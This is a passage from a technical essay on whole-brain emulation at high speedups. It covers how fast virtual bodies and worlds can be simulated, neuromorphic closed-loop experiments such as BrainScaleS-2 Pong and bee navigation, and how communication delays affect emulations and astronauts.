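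The roadmap assumes 1,000 steps per simulated second for spiking neurons and 10,000 for the electrical model, so engineers who can run a brain at s = 1,000 already have hardware that finishes a step in a microsecond or less. That hardware is less help in simulating a body. A nerve signal takes time to reach the next neuron, so within one step the computer can update each neuron more or less separately. But when someone leans on a table, a push at the hand changes the forces under the feet in the same step, and the program has to solve for all of them together.

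A signal from the spinal cord takes 10 milliseconds or more to reach a calf muscle. The emulation includes those nerves, so the brain program computes each signal before it is due at the muscle and can send it early. The brain and physics programs could then exchange signals every few milliseconds instead of at every physics step (the Eon fly's programs do so every 15 milliseconds). Signals to the eyes and jaw travel shorter distances, so the brain program can't send them as far ahead. The physics program must still run 1,000 steps per subjective second.

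Sound has the tightest schedule. Human hearing reaches about 20,000 cycles a second, so the program has to produce at least 40,000 values per subjective second, which leaves 25 nanoseconds for each one at s = 1,000. Simulating the air means calculating these values one after another. Tracing sound along rays avoids this, because once the program knows what made the sound, it can calculate a block of 200 values, or five subjective milliseconds, in parallel. A slightly late block is easy to hide because sound takes ten milliseconds to travel 3.4 metres. Delays in the emulation's own voice are harder to hide, because it should reach the ears in under a millisecond.

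### One robot or eight thousand

Published simulation speeds look far higher than these deadlines require. Most come from robotics, where researchers train controllers by trial and error over billions of steps and run thousands of copies of a robot at once. They care about the total. *GPUSimBench* (2026), which compares simulators including Genesis, MuJoCo Warp and several built on the PhysX engine, measures speed as frames per second added up over all the parallel copies. The speed of each copy is

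R × h / N

where R is the total number of steps per second, h is the simulated time per step and N is the number of copies.

In *LocoMuJoCo*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of speed with the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Each of their steps covers 20 milliseconds, divided into four equal physics steps. They used one desktop processor and one RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. MuJoCo Warp is a version of the MuJoCo physics engine for graphics cards.

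| Program | Copies | Steps per second, total | Speed of each copy (1 = real time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, processor | 1 | 1,126 | 22 |
| MuJoCo, processor | 8 | 8,296 | 21 |
| MuJoCo Warp, graphics card | 1 | 402 | 8 |
| MuJoCo Warp, graphics card | 1,024 | 185,070 | 3.6 |
| MuJoCo Warp, graphics card | 8,192 | 377,642 | 0.9 |

The last row's total of about 7,550 simulated seconds per calendar second is spread across 8,192 robots. Each robot runs slightly slower than real time, so a brain connected to one of them would have no speedup. A single robot runs nearly three times faster on the ordinary processor than on the graphics card. Using eight processes on that processor produces over seven times as many steps in total but doesn't make any individual robot faster.

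A graphics card has thousands of small processing units and runs each physics step as a series of short programs, each of which waits for the one before. Simulating one robot keeps only a few of the units busy, and most of the time is spent waiting. *MuJoCo Warp (MJWarp)*, the documentation from NVIDIA and Google DeepMind, says that the program is optimised for throughput, whereas ordinary MuJoCo is optimised for latency, and that a single step is expected to be slower in the Warp version. Newton, a newer engine that can use MuJoCo Warp for its calculations, probably has the same weakness.

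MuJoCo Warp's developers say that it does not scale as well as ordinary MuJoCo for one large connected body, and that they are still working on how it handles bodies with more than about 60 independent directions of movement. Detailed human models often exceed that number.

*BiGym 2.0* (2026), a set of household tasks for a simulated humanoid, gives a measurement closer to what an emulation needs, because its physics steps are one millisecond long. One copy of the simulation ran at 7 to 11 times real time, including the controller that moves the robot. Each physics step therefore took about 90 to 140 microseconds, close to the 100-microsecond budget at s = 10.

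When the same program also drew pictures for three small cameras, it slowed to between 4 and 6 times real time. It does the two jobs in turn, so the times add up:

1/v = t_physics / h_physics + t_vision / h_vision

Here t is the calendar time that each job takes and h is the subjective time it covers. In the slowest case, physics and control took about 2.8 milliseconds for every 20 simulated milliseconds, and producing the pictures took another 2. The ratios t/h add up to 0.14 + 0.10 = 0.24, so v is a little over 4. Running the two jobs at the same time on separate machines would raise v to about 7, the speed of the slower job. The three pictures were 84 by 84 pixels each, and together they had about a hundredth as many pixels as an ordinary computer screen.

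### Adding muscles and soft tissue

A robot has a few dozen motors, whereas a human body has hundreds of muscles. Most whole-body models treat each muscle as a line that pulls on the bones with a force

F = F_max [a f_l(l) f_v(u) + f_p(l)]

where a is the muscle's activation, between 0 and 1, l is its length and u is how fast it is shortening or lengthening. The functions f_l and f_v describe how length and speed affect its pull, and f_p is the resistance of a stretched muscle. One such formula takes very little time, but a program has to evaluate hundreds of them, find how each muscle wraps around the joints, and then solve for the motion of the whole skeleton.

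In *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity*, Wei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) simulated a body with 700 muscles. They reached 7,107 steps per second on one graphics card, summed over many copies of the body, and 2,469 on a cluster with 224 processor cores, or about 11 per core. If a step covers the 20 milliseconds between the controller's decisions, each body on the cluster ran at about 0.2 times real time. If it means one of their two-millisecond physics steps, each ran at about 0.02 times real time. A fast desktop processor simulating only one body would probably do better than a core in a busy cluster.

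Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic*, trained a body with 416 muscles and found the same trade-off as in the robot tests. Increasing the number of copies from 128 to 8,192 raised the total speed from 1,263 steps per second to about 13,000, but the rate for each body fell from about ten steps per second to fewer than two. These rates include learning time, so they don't give an exact value of v.

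Other muscled models run in real time, so v is at least 1 for them. 80 Level's *Neat Real-Time Interaction With Musculoskeletal Model* reports that Thomas Geijtenbeek, who created the biomechanics program Hyfydy, has demonstrated models that a user can interact with while the models move.

*RLMuscle* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 194 muscles as solid tissue, which can bulge and be squashed, unlike lines of pull. The tissue was made of 468,162 tetrahedra. On one RTX 4090, the program took 18 milliseconds to calculate a twenty-fourth of a second of movement, so it ran at 2.3 times real time. The arm muscles in the roadmap's example had taken 240 seconds per frame. An RTX 4090 can reach at most about 80 teraflops, so the roadmap's figure of 100 teraflops for a muscled body looks too high, at least for this method.

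The body is simplified in ways that matter for an emulation. The soft muscles follow the bones without exerting any force on them, the program does not check whether muscles collide with each other, and there is no skin or fat. The team first tried to include the soft muscles in the loop that controls the body, but the calculation was unstable. In the finished system, muscles modelled as lines move the skeleton, and the program adds the soft ones afterwards. An emulation that bent its arm in this body would see its biceps swell, but the swelling would not affect how the arm moved.

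These measurements give rough present-day values of the world speed limit:

| Simulated body | Conditions | v |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid humanoid | 5 ms steps, no pictures | 22 |
| Rigid humanoid | 1 ms steps, no pictures | 7–11 |
| Rigid humanoid | 1 ms steps, three tiny cameras | 4–6 |
| Muscles as lines, simpler models | Interactive demonstration | at least 1 |
| Muscles as lines, 700 of them | One core of a busy cluster | about 0.2 or less |
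| Soft muscles | Tissue follows the skeleton | 2.3 |

v is about 10 for a rigid body and about 1 for a muscled one. Soft muscles that are only there for appearance run at about 2. A body in which soft tissue, muscles and skeleton all affected one another would probably run slower than real time. An emulation at s = 10 could therefore have a rigid, robot-like body with poor eyesight today. At s = 1,000, that body would have to run 100 times faster than it does now, and a muscled one 1,000 times faster or more.

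These values leave room for improvement. The researchers used ordinary computers and mostly wanted to run many copies at once, and few people have had a reason to simulate a single body a thousand times faster than real time.

### Longer steps and simpler muscles

The easiest remedy is to make h larger. Increasing it from one millisecond to five could make the physics up to five times faster, but fast objects may pass through thin ones. A mug dropped from one metre lands at 4.4 metres per second. At that speed it travels about 4 millimetres during a one-millisecond step and 22 during a five-millisecond step, so a program that checks for contact only at the end of each step could let it fall through a tray. Checking the path within each step prevents this but uses up some of the time saved.

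Long steps also have trouble with hard surfaces. If a program treats a contact as a spring of stiffness k pressing on a mass m, a common simple method of calculation is stable only while

h < 2 √(m/k)

For a 10-gram fingertip on a table with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the time step can be at most two milliseconds. With longer steps, each bounce adds energy and the finger flies off. A designer could use five-millisecond steps by making the table about a sixth as stiff, but a light press of five newtons would then sink the finger 3 millimetres into it instead of half a millimetre, and the table would feel like rubber. Other methods stay stable with long steps, but they damp out the vibrations that make wood feel different from glass.

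Engineers can also cut the number of rounds used to find the contact forces. Al-Hafez and colleagues' single robot ran at 39 times real time on a second task, which had simpler collisions and used three rounds instead of ten, although the tasks differed in other ways too. NVIDIA and Google DeepMind warn that too few rounds can make a simulation inaccurate or unstable.

Simplifying the muscles can make their activity less realistic even when the body still moves well. *Beyond Kinematics* (Ahmad, Borden and Tucker, 2026) trained muscled bodies in two simulators to copy the same 140-second recording of a person walking. The Hyfydy model has tendons that stretch and takes about 7,000 steps per simulated second, while the MuJoCo model has tendons that don't stretch and takes 1,000. Both bodies moved about equally well, but the average correlation between simulated muscle activity and electrical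 recordings from real muscles was 0.40 for Hyfydy and 0.11 for MuJoCo.

Neither result is good, and the two systems also differed in how they learned and how many muscles they had, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effects of the tendons or the shorter steps. The problem would be worse for an emulation, because a trained controller can learn whatever muscle activity makes a simplified body walk, whereas an emulated brain starts with the commands that suited its original muscles. In a body that needs different commands, it would stumble until it relearned how to walk. At s = 1,000, the more faithful simulator's 7,000 steps per simulated second would leave 143 nanoseconds for each step.

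### Learned shortcuts

A neural network can learn to predict a physics simulator's output and then be used in its place. Al-Hafez and colleagues' software includes one such method, SuperMimic, in which a network learns from the simulator how a robot's state changes from one step to the next. The controller then practises on the network's predictions. For their robots, each prediction covers 20 milliseconds. At s = 1,000, that would leave 20 microseconds, or 60,000 processor cycles, to compute each one. A small network on a suitable chip might be fast enough.

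SuperMimic uses its predictions only for short stretches of imagined movement. Each prediction starts from the last one, so small errors can build up until the robot drifts through the floor or slowly gains speed with no force acting on it. An emulation would need more than four million predictions in a row for every subjective day. It would also do things missing from the training data, such as balancing a chair on two legs.

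It therefore seems safer to use learned approximations for parts of the world whose behaviour stays within a narrow range. A network could predict how a muscle bulges at a given length and activation, or how a sleeve folds, while an ordinary physics simulation handles the skeleton and the floor. If the network gets a sleeve slightly wrong, the emulation will probably never notice.

### Computing less of the world

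Human eyes see fine detail only in a patch about as wide as a thumb at arm's length. Drawing the whole visual field that sharply would take roughly 90 million pixels, but the two optic nerves together have only about two million fibres, so most of the detail would never reach the brain. A program can draw the centre of the view sharply and the rest coarsely, as some virtual-reality headsets do.

An emulation's software can predict where the gaze will land by reading the commands to the simulated eye muscles, whereas a headset has to track the eye with a camera. A typical jump of the eye lasts about 30 milliseconds, during which people see very little. At s = 1,000, that gives the program 30 microseconds to prepare the new sharp patch. If the patch is late, the emulation briefly sees a blur where it is looking. Drawing only a small patch sharply mainly reduces the total amount of drawing,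 which was already the easier problem, but it also means that fewer graphics cards share each image and less time is spent coordinating them.

Designers can reduce the computation needed for physics in a similar way. MuJoCo Warp can put motionless objects to "sleep", leaving them out of many of its calculations until something disturbs them. According to NVIDIA and Google DeepMind, this allows scenes with hundreds of independent directions of movement, as long as most of the objects are asleep. A well-furnished room therefore takes little more computation than an empty one while its furniture stays still. The emulation's own body is almost never still, so it is likely to limit how fast the simulation can run when little else in the room is moving.

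A program could go further and use simple rules instead of simulating events that nobody is watching. If the emulation leaves a kettle on in another room, the program can note the time and work out the water's temperature when the emulation comes back. But unwatched accidents, such as a cup sliding off a shelf in an empty kitchen, would then happen only if someone had written a rule for them.

### Chips built for one job

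General-purpose processors spend much of their time fetching data and coordinating their parts. A chip designed for one kind of physics could avoid most of this delay. The closest precedent is Anton, a series of supercomputers that D. E. Shaw Research built to simulate molecules. Molecular simulation also runs in steps that must be computed in order, and the Anton machines complete each step in a few microseconds, even for systems with many thousands of atoms.

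A human skeleton is in some ways a much smaller problem, because a body with 72 independent directions of movement needs only 144 numbers for its positions and speeds. A few hundred muscles add a few thousand more at most, and all these numbers would fit in the fast memory beside the chip's arithmetic units. Contact is the difficult part, because the number of touching points keeps changing and the program has to solve for all the forces together. Still, a one-microsecond step for a rigid or simply muscled body looks hard but not impossible to engineer, and it would raise v to about 1,000.

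The drawback is inflexibility. A chip might have room for only a fixed number of joints and contacts, and a designer who later wanted to add soft skin or a swimming pool would have to wait for a new chip. The chip would also have to sit close to the hardware that runs the brain, because signals take time to travel between separate machines. Researchers have already simulated some simple environments on the same neuromorphic chip as the neurons.

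Even dedicated chips couldn't simulate the world in millisecond steps at s = 1,000,000, because each step would have to finish in one nanosecond. A chip running at 10 GHz instead of 3 GHz would have only ten cycles per step, and light travels only 30 centimetres in that time. The simulation would have to use much longer steps. A neural network that predicted the next 100 subjective milliseconds would have 100 nanoseconds to run, which might be enough for a very small network, but the emulation couldn't catch a ball or button a shirt.

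### Writing directly to the nerves

A program could also skip the pictures and the simulated eye and write signals straight into the optic nerves. Each nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre fires five times a second on average, the two nerves carry about 10 million spikes a second. Three bytes are enough to record a spike, because 21 bits can identify one of two million fibres and the remaining three bits can mark the spike's timing within a short interval.

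| | Real time | s = 10 | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optic-nerve spikes per second | 10 million | 100 million | 10 billion | 10 trillion |
| Data per second | 30 megabytes | 300 megabytes | 30 gigabytes | 30 terabytes |

Thirty gigabytes a second is about half of what a current graphics card's connection to the rest of the computer can carry in one direction. At s = 1,000, sending uncompressed 4K pictures to both eyes 90 times per subjective second would take about 4.5 terabytes a second, which is 150 times the 30-gigabyte rate.

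This greatly reduces data traffic, but the program still has to work out which fibres should fire. For an ordinary scene, that means calculating where the light falls and how this person's retina would respond. The program can skip the optics of the eye, and perhaps many of the retina's roughly 100 million light receptors, but not the physics of the room. Mistakes are also harder to find, because an engineer can see that the colours in a picture are wrong, whereas a faulty stream of spikes looks much like a correct one.

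Direct signals help most when a scene needs hardly any physics, as when the emulation is reading a page of text. A program could store the spike patterns for each letter and shift them as the gaze moves. The eye stops about four times a second during reading, which at s = 1,000,000 leaves about 250 nanoseconds for each stop. That deadline is still hard to meet, but far easier than one nanosecond for a step of physics.

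## Simulated agents that already run a thousand times faster than biology

Researchers at Heidelberg University have run small closed loops at 1,000 times biological speed, with artificial neurons and a simulated world on the same chip. The chip, BrainScaleS-2, is neuromorphic, meaning its circuits imitate nerve cells. One of its networks learned to play a simplified Pong, and another steered a virtual bee home. Neither network emulates a particular brain, but both had to meet the deadlines that a fast emulation would face.

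### Neurons that can't wait

BrainScaleS-2 has a small electronic circuit for each neuron, whereas most computers calculate a neuron's voltage step by step. In each circuit, the voltage on a capacitor represents the voltage across the cell's membrane. The circuit follows the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule as the Eon fly's model neurons, but runs about 1,000 times faster than a living neuron. In the Pong experiment, the leak's time constant was 28.5 microseconds, which corresponds to 28.5 milliseconds in a living neuron. Because every neuron has its own circuit, a larger network needs more hardware but runs just as fast.

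*Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture* (Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2020) notes that analog neurons are harder than digital ones to speed up, slow down or halt. Engineers can pause a program between two steps, but the capacitors in an analog circuit keep leaking charge. This mostly rules out the usual remedy for a slow world, which is to hold the brain back until the world catches up. If an update from the world arrives 100 microseconds late, the neurons have gone without new input for a tenth of a second of their own time.

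Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025) say in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* that operators can lower the speedup within limits by changing the circuits' settings. That could help when the simulated world runs slightly too slowly, but it cannot replace a pause.

### Learning Pong in 25 seconds

In *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018), Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues used a prototype chip with 32 neurons and 1,024 synapses, the connections through which neurons receive signals. The chip also has a small digital processor designed to calculate how synapses change during learning, which the team also used to run a version of Pong. A ball bounces around a square with walls on three sides, and the player slides a paddle along the open side to keep the ball in.

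The square has 32 columns, each with its own input channel. One round goes as follows:

1. The channel for the ball's column sends 20 spikes, ten microseconds apart, to all 32 neurons.
2. The neuron that fires most often determines the column towards which the paddle moves.
3. The processor calculates a reward. It is 1 if the neuron chose the ball's own column, 0.3 less for each column of error, and zero if the error is more than three columns.
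4. The processor adjusts the synapses, and then moves the ball and the paddle.

The adjustment to each synapse is

Δw = β (R − R̄) A

where β is the learning rate, R is the reward and R̄ is a running average of past rewards for that column. A measures how closely the neuron's spikes followed the spikes arriving through that synapse, and a circuit in the synapse records it. If a choice earns more than usual, the synapses that contributed to it get stronger. If it earns less, they get weaker. Nothing in the rule makes the network try new moves, but random electrical noise in the circuits did so anyway. A software copy without noise never did better than chance.

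After 50,000 rounds, the network could aim well enough to catch the ball in about 93 per cent of the columns. This took the chip 25 seconds, compared with about 40 minutes for a software simulation on one core of a desktop processor.

| Time per round | Chip | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.22 ms | 1.2 ms, or 4.3 ms with noise |
| Learning updates | 0.18 ms | about 50 ms |
| Game | negligible | negligible |
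| Total | 0.4 ms | about 50 ms |

Most of the difference comes from the learning updates, and Wunderlich and colleagues say they had not optimised the software for them. The neurons alone took 5 to 20 times as long in software as on the chip. Each round covers 200 milliseconds of neural activity, so the software neurons ran at about 170 times real time without noise and 47 times with it. An ordinary processor can therefore also reach a large speedup on a network this small, but the chip's advantage should grow with the size of the network.

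The whole loop ran slower than the neurons, completing 200 milliseconds of neural activity every 0.4 milliseconds, or 500 times real time. During the learning updates, the neurons kept running without input for 180 milliseconds on their own clock, and the ball didn't move until the updates finished. This did no harm because the game was in effect turn-based, but an emulated person would notice the world freezing for 180 milliseconds after every 200 milliseconds of activity.

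### A bee that finds its way home

A bee looking for food wanders about and then flies straight back to its nest. It does this by path integration, adding up the direction and speed of each stretch of the flight to keep track of where home is. *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the circuit responsible, based on studies of a sweat bee and run on a BrainScaleS-2 prototype chip. The chip's processor simulated the bee's body, sense organs and flat, empty surroundings.

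For the first 50 milliseconds, or 50 seconds of bee time, a program steered the bee at random while the network kept track of the flight. Four compass channels, one for each of north, east, south and west, fired at the rate

r_j = (r_max / 2) [1 + sin(φ + jπ/2)]

where φ is the direction of the head, j runs from 0 to 3 and r_max is 100 spikes per second of bee time. Two more channels, one for each eye, carried the optical flow, the speed at which the scenery moves past.

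Eight memory neurons combined these signals, four on each side of the brain. The memory itself was the strength w of a synapse on each neuron, which changed at every update by

Δw = h (r_flow − r_compass − k)

with h and k constant. The compass signal counts negatively, so when the bee flew north, the memory for north fell and the one for south rose. The strongest memory therefore pointed home.

After 50 milliseconds, two motor neurons took over the steering. Eight other neurons compared the stored direction with the bee's heading, and the bee turned according to the difference in activity between the left and right motor neurons. Its speed never changed. In a typical flight, it reached home about 50 milliseconds later and circled there until the run ended at 200 milliseconds.

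The network had 18 neurons on the chip. In 1,000 test flights, the bee always returned in the right direction and usually stopped at about the right distance. On average, the centre of its circling missed the nest by 4.9 per cent of the typical outward distance. Schreiber and colleagues then used artificial evolution to tune 26 of the network's connection strengths, with 15 bees in each of 320 generations. This cut the average miss to 1.0 per cent.

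Those 4,800 flights took 32 minutes in total and would have taken more than 11 days at biological speed, a speedup of about 500. The neurons ran 1,000 times faster than biology, so the flights themselves took only 16 minutes. Loading the settings and reading out the results presumably took most of the rest.

Part of the bee's brain was ordinary software, because the processor that simulated its world also calculated the changing strengths of its memory synapses. Spikes from one neuron to another left the chip and came back through a second, programmable chip, because the prototype had no router of its own. The circuit also does only one of the many things a bee's brain does. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) classes it with experiments that use reduced or task-specific circuits rather than an animal's complete set of neurons.

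### Why these worlds could keep up

Running the simulated world next to the neurons almost eliminates message travel time. A round trip between an ordinary computer and an attached device can easily take 100 microseconds, which is a tenth of a subjective second at s = 1,000. The processor on BrainScaleS-2 can read the neurons' spike counts and send them new spikes directly.

It still has to calculate those spikes in time, and even for the bee there was little time to spare. The processor ran at 100 MHz, about a thirtieth the speed of a desktop processor. It updated the bee's world every 100 microseconds, or 10,000 cycles, but it also had to send sensory spikes every ten microseconds. The programmers therefore split each update into three pieces that fitted between the spikes.

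Schreiber (2020), in the doctoral thesis on the same work, *Accelerated neuromorphic cybernetics*, explains that this is also the main reason for the limit of 100 spikes per second of bee time. Researchers had recorded up to 150 per second in the flow-sensing neurons of real bees. Schreiber simplified the senses because the artificial neurons couldn't slow down, and more frequent spikes would have left the processor too little time for everything else.

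The calculations themselves were easy. To move the bee, the processor only had to update its position and heading. There was nothing to touch or bump into, and the optical flow came from a short formula based on speed and turning, so the program never had to draw a scene. A human body needs far more:

| | Pong player | Virtual bee | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 32 | 18 | about 86 billion in the brain |
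| Sensory channels | 32, one active at a time | 6 | about 2 million in the optic nerves alone |
| Outputs | one target column | 2 motor neurons | about 600 muscles |
| What the world program tracks | ball and paddle | position and heading | at least 144 numbers for a rigid skeleton, plus nearby objects |
| Time between world updates, on the neurons' clock | 400 ms | 100 ms | about 1 ms |

The bee's six channels carried at most 600 spikes per subjective second, while a person's optic nerves carry around 10 million. The last row matters more for latency. With a physics step every subjective millisecond, a 3 GHz processor has 3,000 cycles per step at s = 1,000. The bee's much slower processor had more than three times as many for a far simpler calculation. The bee is good evidence that a brain and its world can stay synchronised at s = 1,000, but it provides almost no evidence about whether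 anyone can simulate a human body that fast.

### Balancing a pole on Loihi 2

In a newer experiment, *All On-Board*, Nesbit, Michel and colleagues (2026) similarly put both a learning program and its world on Intel's Loihi 2, a neuromorphic research chip with digital neurons. The task was CartPole, a standard exercise in pushing a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The program is a table of 72 situations with a score for each of the two pushes, so it isn't a model of a brain, but the timings are useful.

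Each step covers 20 milliseconds of simulated time. The chip took 58 microseconds per step while learning, about 340 times real time, and 13 microseconds afterwards, about 1,550 times real time. A laptop processor ran at about 120 and 160 times real time, so the chip was nearly three times faster during learning and ten times faster afterwards.

A single programmable neuron computed all the physics, which involves only four variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed. Loihi 2 had no built-in sine function, so Nesbit and colleagues replaced sin θ with 0.982 θ, which is accurate enough for the small angles in this task. They also had to use less precise arithmetic and poorer random numbers than on the laptop. The team thinks these compromises probably explain why training on the chip was less successful, even though the simulation was fast enough. At best,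 36 per cent of the programs trained on the chip solved the task, compared with 62 per cent on the laptop.

### Adding more chips

More recent work in Heidelberg has included connecting BrainScaleS-2 to physical devices. For example, in *Real-time processing of analog signals on accelerated neuromorphic hardware*, Stradmann, Schemmel and colleagues (2026) used microphones and a motor to make it turn towards sounds. The group is also linking chips together, which matters more for a large brain with a virtual body.

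A full-size BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neurons. Ilmberger and Schemmel have connected four chips and expect that at least 120 could work together, for a total of about 61,000 neurons, less than half the number in Eon's fly model. A human brain would need about 170 million of these chips, although Ilmberger and Schemmel attribute the low density mostly to old design choices and reused parts.

A spike takes 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to travel between chips, and the 120-chip system is expected to add about 0.4 microseconds. At s = 1,000, the total is one or two milliseconds of the neurons' time, which many brain circuits could probably tolerate because signals in a living brain are delayed too. At s = 1,000,000, the delay would be more than a subjective second, and the network would stop working long before simulating its body became a problem.

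For more complicated worlds, Wunderlich and colleagues suggest running the simulation on a separate computer or spreading it over the processors of many chips. At s = 1,000, the connection to a separate computer would be fast enough if it matched the one between chips, but the computer would still have to finish each physics step within a microsecond.

Spreading the work across chips would suit parts of the body that don't depend on one another from moment to moment, such as distant patches of skin, but not the skeleton, whose contact forces have to be solved together. Each full-size chip has two processors, which run at 250 MHz and so get only 250 cycles each in a one-microsecond step. Sending a single message between two chips takes about as long as the whole step.

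## Sharing a world with other minds, fast and slow

An emulation at s = 1,000 experiences about 82 years in a calendar month. A well-made virtual town would spare it the sensory deprivation of the McGill cubicles, but if nobody else lived there, the emulation would still spend those years in solitary confinement.

### Simulated neighbours

Game designers fill their towns with non-player characters, which a program controls. Hanson expects intelligent ones to be too expensive for most of the virtual worlds that emulations use. A short script is enough for a shopkeeper who only sells bread, but one who can remember a customer for forty years, take offence and later forgive needs something close to a human mind. If emulating a brain is the only way to get such a mind, running the shopkeeper costs as much as running the customer.

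A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, roughly estimates that each emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (data-centre graphics processors) and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run at up to about five times real time. Giving one emulation five others for company would therefore add $100,000 to $400,000 an hour.

Copying an existing emulation avoids scanning another brain, but the copy needs its own hardware, and at first it has the same memories as the original, so it has nothing new to tell it. Hanson expects emulations to avoid having two copies of the same person in one social setting. He thinks employers will more often copy whole teams, whose members already know each other and mostly socialise among themselves.

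Hanson's argument about cost also depends on his assumption that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when the first emulations arrived. That assumption now looks doubtful. Language models can already hold long conversations on far less hardware than an emulated brain would need, and the memo's forecast is that human-level AI will come before emulations.

Such a companion would still have to be quick. People speak about 150 words a minute, so a companion for an emulation at s = 1,000 would have to produce 2,500 words a second. Language models usually produce words one after another, and a model that writes 100 words a second could keep up only to s = 40. Nobody knows whether a person would be content with this kind of company for 82 years. It would be safer to provide other emulations that run at about the same speed.

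### How far apart fast friends can live

Two emulations at s = 1,000 can talk as naturally as two people in a kitchen, provided that signals between their computers arrive quickly enough. Hanson's test is that the delay should be shorter than a reaction time. A fast human reaction takes about a tenth of a second, which at speedup s is 0.1/s seconds of physical time. A signal has to reach the other computer and return within that time, so the greatest distance between the two is

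d = w × 0.1 / (2s)

where w is the speed of the signal. At s = 1,000 the reaction lasts 100 microseconds. Light in a vacuum covers 30 kilometres in that time, or 15 kilometres each way, which is the limit Hanson gives.

Light travels about a third more slowly in ordinary optical fibre than in a vacuum, and network equipment adds further delay, for which the last row of the table allows 20 microseconds per round trip.

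| | s = 10 | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth-of-a-second reaction, in physical time | 10 ms | 100 µs | 100 ns |
| Greatest distance, light in a vacuum | 1,500 km | 15 km | 15 m |
| Greatest distance, optical fibre | 1,000 km | 10 km | 10 m |
| Optical fibre plus equipment | 1,000 km | 8 km | none |

At s = 10, emulations running across much of western Europe could share a virtual room. At s = 1,000 they would have to run in the same city, and at s = 1,000,000 in the same machine, within 15 metres of each other. Even one brain might not fit in that space on present hardware, since 20,000 graphics processors, at 72 to a rack, fill almost 280 racks.

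Conversation alone is less demanding. Telephone engineers usually try to keep the one-way delay below 150 milliseconds. If that limit applies in subjective time, it allows 30 kilometres of fibre at s = 1,000. A signal through 5,600 kilometres of fibre, roughly the distance from London to New York, takes at least 56 milliseconds for the round trip. In subjective time, that is about half a second at s = 10, 56 seconds at s = 1,000, and more than 15 hours at s = 1,000,000.

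A handshake is harder to simulate than a conversation. The physics program has to solve for both hands together, in steps that last one microsecond of real time at s = 1,000. Light travels only 300 metres in that time, so the two bodies have to run on the same machine or on machines very close together. Both brains also have to be nearby so that their own limbs don't lag.

Online games deal with a milder form of this problem. Each player's computer moves that player's own body immediately and shows a predicted or slightly outdated version of everyone else. Two emulations 15 kilometres apart could walk and talk together this way, but if they tried to shake hands, one might reach for a hand that had already moved.

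### Talking to people at normal speed

Moving the computers closer together doesn't reduce the time a slower partner takes to think. The table shows how long an emulation would wait for a biological person to reply, counting an overnight reply as 12 hours.

| | s = 10 | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply that takes one second | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
| A message that takes one minute to speak | 10 minutes | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
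| One-minute messages in both directions | 20 minutes | 34 hours | 3.8 years |
| An overnight answer | 5 days | 1.4 years | 1,400 years |

An emulation at s = 1,000 couldn't listen to a person directly. A voice with a pitch of 200 hertz would reach it as one vibration every five seconds, far too low to hear. Software would have to record the message and play it back 1,000 times faster, and it would have to slow the emulation's own speech by the same factor. The wait after the emulation has finished speaking is therefore

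wait = s × (listening time + thinking time + speaking time)

The full speaking time counts because playback that started early would run out of words. A minute of listening, a second of thought and a minute of speech bring the bracket to 121 seconds, as in the third row.

A fast emulation would also find biological people's faces hard to follow. In a passage Milan quotes, Bostrom describes a friend who drops a teacup and only gradually takes on "the aspect of a frozen oops". In *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, io9's interview with Hanson, the writer concludes that most emulations would find talking to biological people excruciating.

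### What delays do to astronauts and their families

Nobody has yet lived at a different speed from everyone else, but astronauts and volunteers in mock spacecraft have worked and talked over delayed communication links. Karasinski, Landon and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research in Preparation for Missions*, reviewed about 20 years of this research for NASA. Of the 52 experiments they coded, 15 were relevant to spaceflight and measured the effects of delay.

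Calls home from the Moon have the shortest delays. In *Fly Me to the Moon* (2025), Dev, Moody and colleagues recruited 35 people similar to astronauts, each paired with a family member elsewhere. Every pair had six weekly video calls, with one-way delays of 0, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 seconds. Even after calls with a delay, participants felt better about the relationship than they had before the call. But when the delay was 8 seconds or more, relationships and well-being were worse than after calls without a delay. Every delay reduced the quality of communication, and participants expected that six months of such calls would harm their relationships.

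*Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes an experiment in which three astronauts and 18 people on the ground carried out six tasks with normal communication and four with a delay of 50 seconds each way. According to Karasinski and colleagues, the delays lowered the crew's reported well-being and the quality of communication, and were associated with stress and frustration. However, the two sets of tasks differed. All three scientific experiments took place without a delay, while the delayed tasks included cleaning and loading rubbish into a cargo ship. The astronauts thought the study had too few tasks, and that some needed too little communication to show much.

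Longer delays disrupted teamwork in a simulation that NASA ran over three years. For *Organizing for Mars* (2023), Lungeanu, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues asked four specialist teams to design a well on Mars together, with a delay of 0, 60 or 180 seconds each way. Delay and social isolation affected how long tasks took, how information spread between people and how well the teams performed. In another experiment, summarised by Karasinski and colleagues, people had to pass messages on to the right recipient. Four out of five messages arrived with no delay, but only one in five with a delay of 180 seconds.

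*Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (Diamond, Leon and de León, 2025) reports on mission controllers during a 21-day mock mission. With a 20-minute delay each way, the controllers left about 17 per cent of their tasks incomplete and made errors on six record forms, compared with no incomplete tasks and one form with errors in real time. Their workload scores rose by about 5 points on routine tasks and 6 on emergencies, but their stress did not change significantly.

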